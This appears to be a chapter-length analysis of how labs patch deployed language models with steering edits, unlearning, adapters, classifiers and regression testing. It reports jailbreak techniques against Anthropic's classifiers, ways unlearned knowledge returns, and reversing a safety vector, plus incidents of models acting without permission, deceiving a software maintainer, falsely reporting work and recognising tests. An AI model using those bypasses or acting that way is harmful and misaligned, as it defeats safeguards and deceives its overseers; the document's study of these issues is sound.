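Alignment failures are usually broader than a single fact, so an editor has to change a tendency. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found a direction v that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in a safety-trained model, then changed the weights of models that other people had fine-tuned from it:

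W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

The edit multiplies the part of the layer's output that points along v by 1 + λ. Across eight versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by 4.9 points on average, and the edit raised it by 8.5. Over-refusal and general ability changed little. On Qwen models, safety gains came with more over-refusal and a larger loss of general ability. The researchers packaged the edit as an adapter, so an operator can detach it. But publishing the patch is risky, because anyone can weaken a model's refusals by subtracting the same direction instead of adding it.

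### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. The lab usually trains the model to stop producing the unwanted material while preserving its other abilities. This training can hide the material without removing it.

Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. To save memory, operators often round each weight to one of a limited set of values. If unlearning changed a weight by less than the gap between those values, the weight may round to the same value it would have had without unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that compressing Llama 2 7B to 4 bits per weight did the most damage to unlearning, while 8-bit compression kept results closer to those before compression.

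Fine-tuning on harmless text can also bring back knowledge that a lab has removed. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten facts returned after training on text that had the same format as the forgotten material but was about different people or things. A customer could therefore undo the lab's work by accident while fine-tuning the model.

With some newer methods, removed knowledge is less likely to return. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a method that removed knowledge of hazardous biology from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Compression and harmless fine-tuning raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 points. Removed knowledge therefore does not always return, but a lab would have to test whether it does before relying on the removal.

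### How far the comparison with software holds

A vendor can deliver soft prompts and adapters much like software patches. They are small and quick to make, and the vendor can number each version and withdraw it. The resemblance is weaker when a customer needs several.

Experiments by Arif and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that joining patches can correct several faults. The researchers trained patches for toxicity, bias and refusal on Llama 2. With the three joined end to end, the model gave safe responses to all the harmful requests but failed 93% of the toxicity prompts. When they trained one patch on the three faults in turn, the model failed 85% of the toxicity prompts. Averaging three separate patches gave the worst results, as the model failed 99% of the toxicity prompts and gave safe responses to only 8% of the harmful requests, compared with 10% for the unpatched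 model.

Adapters can also interfere with each other. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters in the simplest way cut a Llama model's coding score from 0.628 to 0.445 and its maths score from 0.707 to 0.603. Better merging methods lowered the scores much less. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights the adapters separately for each input instead of using a fixed merge, and found little sign of destructive interference. A vendor could use this approach to apply a patch only to relevant inputs, as long as the software recognises them.

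A customer who runs the model can also leave a patch off. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 combinations, too many for the vendor to test thoroughly. A provider that hosts the model can apply the patch itself. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models. The customer never receives the adapter, so can't remove it. The researchers repeatedly damaged a model's safety with a little harmful training, then trained the adapter to repair it, so that one adapter would work after varying amounts of damage. On one Llama model, fine-tuning on harmful examples had left 11% of responses safe, and the adapter raised this to 100%. Accuracy on customers' tasks changed by no more than 1.7 points.

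The most fundamental difference between patching software and patching a model is that software often has a precise specification. If a program reads past the end of a file, a programmer can state what it should do instead and check that the corrected code does it. Nobody can define sycophancy or harmfulness that precisely, so a lab has to train and test a patch against examples and scores. A model can improve its score by giving stock answers, as the patched Vicuna may have done. Software specifications are often incomplete, and software patches also cause regressions. But a programmer can usually trace which parts of a program depend on the changed code, while a patch of fifty extra embeddings can affect every answer the model gives.

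None of these studies reports a large lab shipping such a patch to customers, but Anthropic has used steering in testing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated from its activations. They did this to get a more accurate test result, not to correct the model that customers used.

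A lab that runs its models on its own servers also has less to gain from a small patch file, because it can replace the weights for everyone at once. These patches are more useful to vendors whose customers run their own copies. Outsiders can't rule out that the large labs use them without disclosing it, since a provider could add a soft prompt or steering vector without changing a model's name.

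## Classifiers placed around the model

Large labs openly use another kind of add-on, a set of classifiers that check the messages going into and out of the model. The classifiers can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but they don't change the main model, which would still give that answer without them.

### What a classifier reads

A classifier produces a score, such as the estimated probability that a conversation is about making a chemical weapon. The operator sets a threshold, and the software around the model acts on any score above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also more harmless ones.

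An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the main model replies. It can prevent a harmful answer, but it has to judge the prompt without seeing the model's reply.

An output classifier scores the model's answer. Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that updates its score after every token. The wrapper stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold, though the user may already have read a harmless beginning. The wrapper needs testing too. In one of Anthropic's trials, an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

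A whole-conversation classifier, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt. This matters when an answer looks harmless by itself and its meaning is clear only from the prompt.

A probe reads the main model's activations instead of its text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

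p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for the current token, w and b are parameters learned in training, and σ is the same function as in DPO. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

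### What happens after a hit

When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can block the answer, which gives the most protection but also denies answers to users who meant no harm. It can also let the conversation continue and alert someone. For example, in September 2025, OpenAI planned to notify parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if ChatGPT detected that the teenager was in acute distress (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

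Labs can also pass the conversation to a person or a stronger model for review. A review may come too late to stop one answer, but it can reveal an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find such attacks.

Finally, the wrapper can reroute the request to another model, so the user still gets an answer. At launch, Fable 5 handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it told users when it did.

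### Why most alarms are false

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would correctly flag 950 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000.

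| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations are harmful. In general, if r is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

Share of alarms that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% barely helps, because it adds only 50 catches and leaves the 100,000 false alarms unchanged. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 105,000.

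These numbers affect what the wrapper should do when it flags a conversation. If staff spent two minutes on each flagged conversation, reviewing them would take about 3,400 hours a day, or more than 400 full-time staff. Blocking flagged conversations would frustrate 100,000 innocent users a day, which a lab might accept when screening for weapons but not for a mild fault such as wordiness. Rerouting them to a second model does less harm per false alarm, as long as that model is nearly as good.

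A second, more careful classifier can also check everything the first one flags. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false alarms, about 900 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms remain. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, because a second classifier that wrongly flags the same harmless chemistry questions as the first will remove few false alarms.

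### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks are misuse rather than alignment failures, but Sharma and colleagues suggest that the same method could be adapted to misaligned models. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field and so could give an untrained person reliable help at every stage of a long process.

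#### Training from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explanations of school chemistry. The permitted list limits over-refusal by showing the classifier what it should not block.

A language model without safety training writes requests that fit the rules on both lists and answers them. Other software translates these examples, rephrases them, or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model invents more attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors, then trains the classifier by fine-tuning a language model on the whole set.

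#### The first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten dangerous questions using one technique. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent around 4,700 hours on the task, plausibly between 3,200 and 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

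A second version used a smaller model as the classifier and a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points), and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers had not tested this version, so its resistance to determined people was less certain. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

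#### The second generation

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others had the model disguise its answer. These techniques also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and 32% with another. The large difference between the two techniques worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy less.

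The Anthropic team first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which cost 50% more to run. They then added a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on about 10%. In the final system, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5%. The second stage then averages the probe's score with a separate classifier's score, weighting them nearly equally. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two text classifiers do.

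Each conversation used to train the probe had one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may start innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

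| System | Running cost, relative to the first design | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

A serious bypass here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rate for the final system comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025.

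The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much to run as Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports that it fell 87%, from 0.38% of queries to 0.05%. But when the team rebuilt the older design for comparison, that version refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Even at 0.05%, a service with 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them, nearly all harmless if harmful queries are as rare as in the example above.

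The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because testers found only one serious bypass of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have expected three or four, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Testers in the same programme had also found none for the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

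### Updating the wrapper

A lab can retrain or replace a classifier without changing the main model's weights, because the two are separate programs. The update therefore can't make the main model lose skills or become misaligned. If the new classifier is worse, the lab can put the old one back. The update can also reach customers who have pinned an old snapshot of the model, if their requests pass through the lab's wrapper. Probes are harder to reuse. Each one depends on the activations of a particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

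In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a classifier could adapt to new jailbreaks. They assumed that some jailbreaks would always succeed at first and that the lab would notice them afterwards. For each of six types of attack, they took one successful example and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on it. They then fine-tuned an input classifier on these variations and on harmless requests. New attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more variations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped little.

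These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic did something similar with a far more capable model in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

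The new classifier closed the gap used by the Amazon technique, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, a small bypass usually reaches only harmless requests, and Anthropic considers the Amazon technique such a bypass. Anthropic says the technique gave attackers nothing new, since older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

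Anthropic later made another classifier less strict. When Fable 5 launched, this classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. A lab can release a model with a broad classifier and refine the classifier later, but some legitimate users will have a worse product in the meantime.

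### Rerouting without notice

OpenAI applied rerouting to a problem closer to alignment failure, the way ChatGPT responded to people in distress. On September 2, 2025, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick. Rerouting also let the company protect people using GPT-4o without retraining that model.

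OpenAI began testing the system later that month, and users noticed before the company explained it. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The announcement had given "acute distress" as its example, but Turley spoke more broadly of "sensitive and emotional topics".

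The triggers were also broad in practice. The Decoder describes a user's technical analysis in which harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, people complained of being switched after venting about work or writing violent scenes for Dungeons & Dragons. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and most of the replies were sharply critical.

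Paying subscribers objected most to losing a choice they thought they had paid for. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater". Another asked for a way to lock a chat to GPT-4o, in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on a stable tone to organise their thoughts or manage stress, and that the changes made ChatGPT harder to use.

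These complaints came from unusually engaged users, and most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model. Letting users turn off the router would also have weakened its protection, because those who had grown attached to GPT-4o's flattery were probably the most likely to turn it off. But that doesn't justify hiding the change of model, since OpenAI could have shown the model's name beside each rerouted answer and left the router on.

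Anthropic also hid some of its switches between models. It told users when Fable 5 passed a question about cybersecurity or biology to another model, but not when it downgraded some requests about advanced AI development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users learned of this from a 319-page safety document. The day after launch, Anthropic promised to make these switches visible and to give API customers a reason for each refusal. It later apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A notice can help attackers learn what triggers a classifier, but without one a researcher may mistake the weaker model's work for Fable 5's.

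Visible rerouting still makes a model harder to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or rerouted those prompts to Opus 4.8. Some organisations also withheld their private test questions because of Anthropic's new data retention rule.

### Faults that classifiers miss

Classifiers work best when the harm is recognisable in the text. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. Classifiers work less well on the many alignment failures that depend on facts outside the text.

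Flattery, for example, is hard for a classifier to catch. "This is a strong plan" is a good answer if the plan is strong, so the classifier would have to assess the plan, perhaps as well as the main model could. Labs use AI graders to score sycophancy, but mostly in training and testing, where a grader's random errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers. If a classifier screened live answers, each error would block a good answer or let a flattering one through.

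False reports of completed work are even harder to recognise. "I ran the tests and they all passed" reads the same whether or not the model ran them. To catch a false report, the wrapper needs a record of the model's actions to compare with its claims. Software can make this comparison when the record is complete and the claim is specific, but a vague claim such as "I checked the main sources" is difficult to verify.

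OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest about its actions and acted without permission, and both faults depend on such context. Pearl reports that the model sometimes used outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe. A wrapper could block forbidden tools, but whether the use of a permitted tool was acceptable depended on what the user had authorised. Labs can try to correct such faults in a later model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

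A harmful sequence can also consist of steps that are acceptable on their own. An agent may read a customer list, compress it and upload it to a file-sharing site, and each action might be part of its job. A classifier that checks one step at a time will miss the leak. One that checks the whole task is more likely to catch it, but it has to process much more input and still needs information about what the user wanted.

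OpenAI had the same problem with conversations about self-harm and violence, where a request that looks harmless can become alarming because of something the user said days earlier. A specially trained model now writes short notes about earlier warning signs, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT uses only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the update improved safe responses by 39% on suicide and self-harm and 52% on harm to others, in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user with suspicion in later conversations.

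### One model with and without classifiers

A lab can substantially change a product by changing the safeguards around the model, without changing the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and launched at the same price, but Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones in place.

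In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Mythos 5, which showed about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share the same underlying model. By the same reasoning, a fault discovered later in Mythos 5 would probably be present in Fable 5 too.

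In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a fault. It ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with seven models, gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

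The setup encouraged some of this behaviour. The exercises were hard, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the right instructions. AISI could not establish when the model knew its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", although it apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise.

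Fable 5's classifiers would probably have stopped these runs early, but only because the assigned task was hacking. They screen for dangerous cybersecurity content, whereas the alignment failure was that the model deceived people and went beyond its task. If Fable 5 deceived a supplier while doing someone's bookkeeping, a cybersecurity classifier would have little to detect.

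## Measuring what a fix breaks

Any of these fixes can damage something that worked before. One line in a system prompt lowered a Claude Code test score by 3%, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Average scores often hide such damage because improvements on other tasks cancel it out.

### Counting the answers that get worse

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tasks before and after a fix, and accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. The fix may have corrected 20 answers and left the rest alone, but it may also have done this:

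| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip and a change from wrong to right a positive flip, so the fix caused 50 negative flips and 70 positive flips. The fix is a regression for a customer whose product relies on some of the 50 tasks the model now gets wrong, even though the average score went up.

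*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, measures this with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

The negative flip rate in the example is 5%. Other papers use the same name for a different fraction. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 6.25%. A very accurate model always has a low rate because it makes few errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also measures the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which in the example is 50 out of 180, or 28%.

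Flips matter partly because people learn when to trust a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI's predictions of hospital readmission are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts its predictions.

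The researchers tested this idea with a game. Paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents. Players could also pass the object to a perfect solver, which earned nothing, so they made money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin became 85% accurate. Players did better after the update if Marvin made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than players who had received no update.

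### Updates that preserve old answers

A developer can train a new version to avoid negative flips. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty to the usual training loss:

Total loss = L(all examples) + λ × L(examples the old version got right)

Training then gives the new version an extra penalty for getting something wrong that the old version got right. In tests on three kinds of prediction, including deaths in hospital, a small λ prevented some new errors with little loss of accuracy. Larger values prevented more but made the new version less accurate overall.

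The problem is just as common in language models. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same test of common sense. Accuracy barely changed, from 74.86% to 74.76%, yet 11.59% of the questions went from right to wrong. The researchers then trained an adapter for Llama 2. They trained the adapted model to imitate the new version wherever it already predicted the correct next token, and the old version elsewhere. This cut the negative flips by 34%, and by 40% on another test. It also raised accuracy to 79.27%, so part of the reduction came from making fewer mistakes overall. The adapter hardly helped when the new model was much better than the old one.

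*FlipGuard* (2024) addresses negative flips, where a model gets wrong what it previously got right, caused by preference training, which a lab might use for an alignment patch. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applied the same concern to a model that should decline unanswerable questions about images. The method changes the model's answers only by replacing some with refusals. The researchers set the refusal threshold using separate images, where they could measure how many correct answers the model would lose. A lab could treat other alignment fixes the same way, by setting the highest acceptable negative flip rate in advance and then reducing the fault as far as that limit allows.

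Another option is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one will probably get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of negative flips in updates to open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new version's low confidence in its answer. On harder mathematics and on code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped. No sign was best for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, confidence was also much less informative when the researchers included questions that the old version had got wrong, as a lab would have to in real use.

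In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one trial gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three tasks, on a set of 164 programming tasks. Using this method for an alignment fix would also send some users back to a model that still has the fault.

### How many tests a small loss requires

Test results are noisy, so a lab has to decide how small a loss it wants to detect. Suppose a fix lowers the true success rate from 70% to 67%. The lab wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is:

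n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, n is about 3,760. Running that many tests is practical for short questions but takes a lot of compute for agent tasks that run for hours. Rare faults need even larger samples. To detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 2 in 1,000, the lab would need about 23,500 conversations per version.

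Giving both versions the same tasks is usually much cheaper. Tasks that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better, so only the tasks where they differ add noise. Using a formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the smallest difference d that a lab can detect with 80% power is approximately:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(s / n)

Here s is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ. For a fall of 3 points, this gives:

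| Share of tasks on which the versions differ | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 440 |
| 12% | 1,050 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 43% | 3,770 |

The last row shows the case where the two versions' successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. A narrow patch that leaves most answers alone therefore takes fewer tasks to check than a whole new model. But 1,000 tasks are still too few for the example at the start of this section, where the versions differed on 12% of tasks. If the fix had made no real difference overall, those 120 tasks would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50 about 7% of the time.

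The lab won't know s in advance, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the necessary sample size from a small pilot and then adding a margin. Collecting several answers to each question also helps, because a model's answers may vary. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

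Repeated answers also help separate real flips from chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions, ten times each. For the Llama update, Cacioli compared the results with the usual method, which takes each version's single most likely answer. That method missed 42% of the questions on which the success rate had changed, and 25% of the flips it reported were noise. It can miss a fall from nine right answers in ten to six, for example, because the most likely answer may stay the same.

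Running many tests makes false alarms likely. If a lab checks 100 abilities at the 5% significance level, it should expect about five false alarms from a fix that broke nothing. It can use new tasks to repeat the tests that raised an alarm, or require stronger evidence from every test, which takes more tasks.

### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and reported a large fall in the model's ability to tell whether a number was prime.

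In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed, not its skill. They also argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which a lab doesn't repeat, and that regular fine-tuning changes which capabilities it displays. They criticised the original paper's coding test too, because it failed the June snapshot for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

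Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June snapshot classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite. The two teams' different choices of composites explain much of their disagreement about the March snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half were probably even, and the March snapshot could recognise those easily.

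The revised paper also points to a cause. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, and the March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average, while the June snapshot wrote about four. Without that request, the March snapshot scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage depended on an instruction that the June snapshot did not follow. This fits the view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the written steps were real reasoning. In one answer, the March snapshot listed the divisors it needed to check and then gave its conclusion without checking them.

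Neither team showed that GPT-4 had lost a capability. To do that, a tester would have to try many prompts and find that none of them restored the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this may matter little to a business, because its product can break whether or not the capability remains. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were improving or declining in general.

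Other tracking suggests that changes this large are unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some of them daily, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%. But a small average shift can hide many changes on individual questions. In Cacioli's 2026 comparison, Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. The evidence for the losses is weaker than for the gains, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses. Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse at law, while Llama 3.1 did the reverse.

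### Old incidents and interacting fixes

Software engineers turn each bug they fix into a permanent test, so that they notice if it returns. A lab can do the same with alignment failures by saving the conversation that exposed the fault, removing personal details, and writing variations of it, along with similar cases that call for a different response. Every later version of the model then has to pass these tests. The lab should keep some of the variations out of training, because a model trained on all of them could pass and still have the fault.

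Labs can also use past incidents to test how they check changes. After Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the change that had made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. With access to the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not when running on Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code.

A collection of past incidents can't cover a fault nobody has seen, and several fixes can combine to produce such a fault. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten fixes on 1,050 tasks each would take more than a million runs.

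Ablation needs far fewer runs. Ten fixes require 11 versions, one with every fix and ten with a different fix removed from each, or about 11,500 runs. Ablation can catch a fix that does harm only in combination with others, but it fails when two fixes cause the same harm independently. If two lines in a prompt each make answers too short, answers stay too short when either line is removed, so both lines look harmless. The lab can find such cases by also removing fixes in pairs, starting with those that affect the same behaviour.

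### Staged release and waiting periods

In a staged release, the lab gives the new version to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. A service with 100 million conversations a day can test the new version on a million of them in a day by using 1% of its traffic. The two groups have different conversations, so the lab loses the advantage of pairing, but the large sample makes up for this. With a million conversations in each group, the lab could detect a rise in a fault's rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.13 in 1,000.

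Comparing the old and new versions of a model in a small staged release reveals only the faults the lab measures. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gave good results because users liked the flattery. A lab therefore needs to choose which warning signs to measure before the release, and also have people read some of the conversations.

Some faults also take time to appear, whatever the size of the group. The Claude Code memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test of new sessions would have missed it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop. A lab may therefore hold a release at one stage for a fixed time, which engineers call a soak period, even if the early results look good. When the update is itself a fix, this delay leaves everyone outside the first group with the old fault for longer.

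Overlapping releases make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users on different dates, and their combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The company began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A lab can make such problems easier to trace by spacing out its changes, or by keeping a small group of users on the old version until all the releases are finished.

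### Models that recognise tests

Pre-release test results are reliable only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. GPT-5.2 could identify almost all of OpenAI's conventional tests, and newer models tend to be better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

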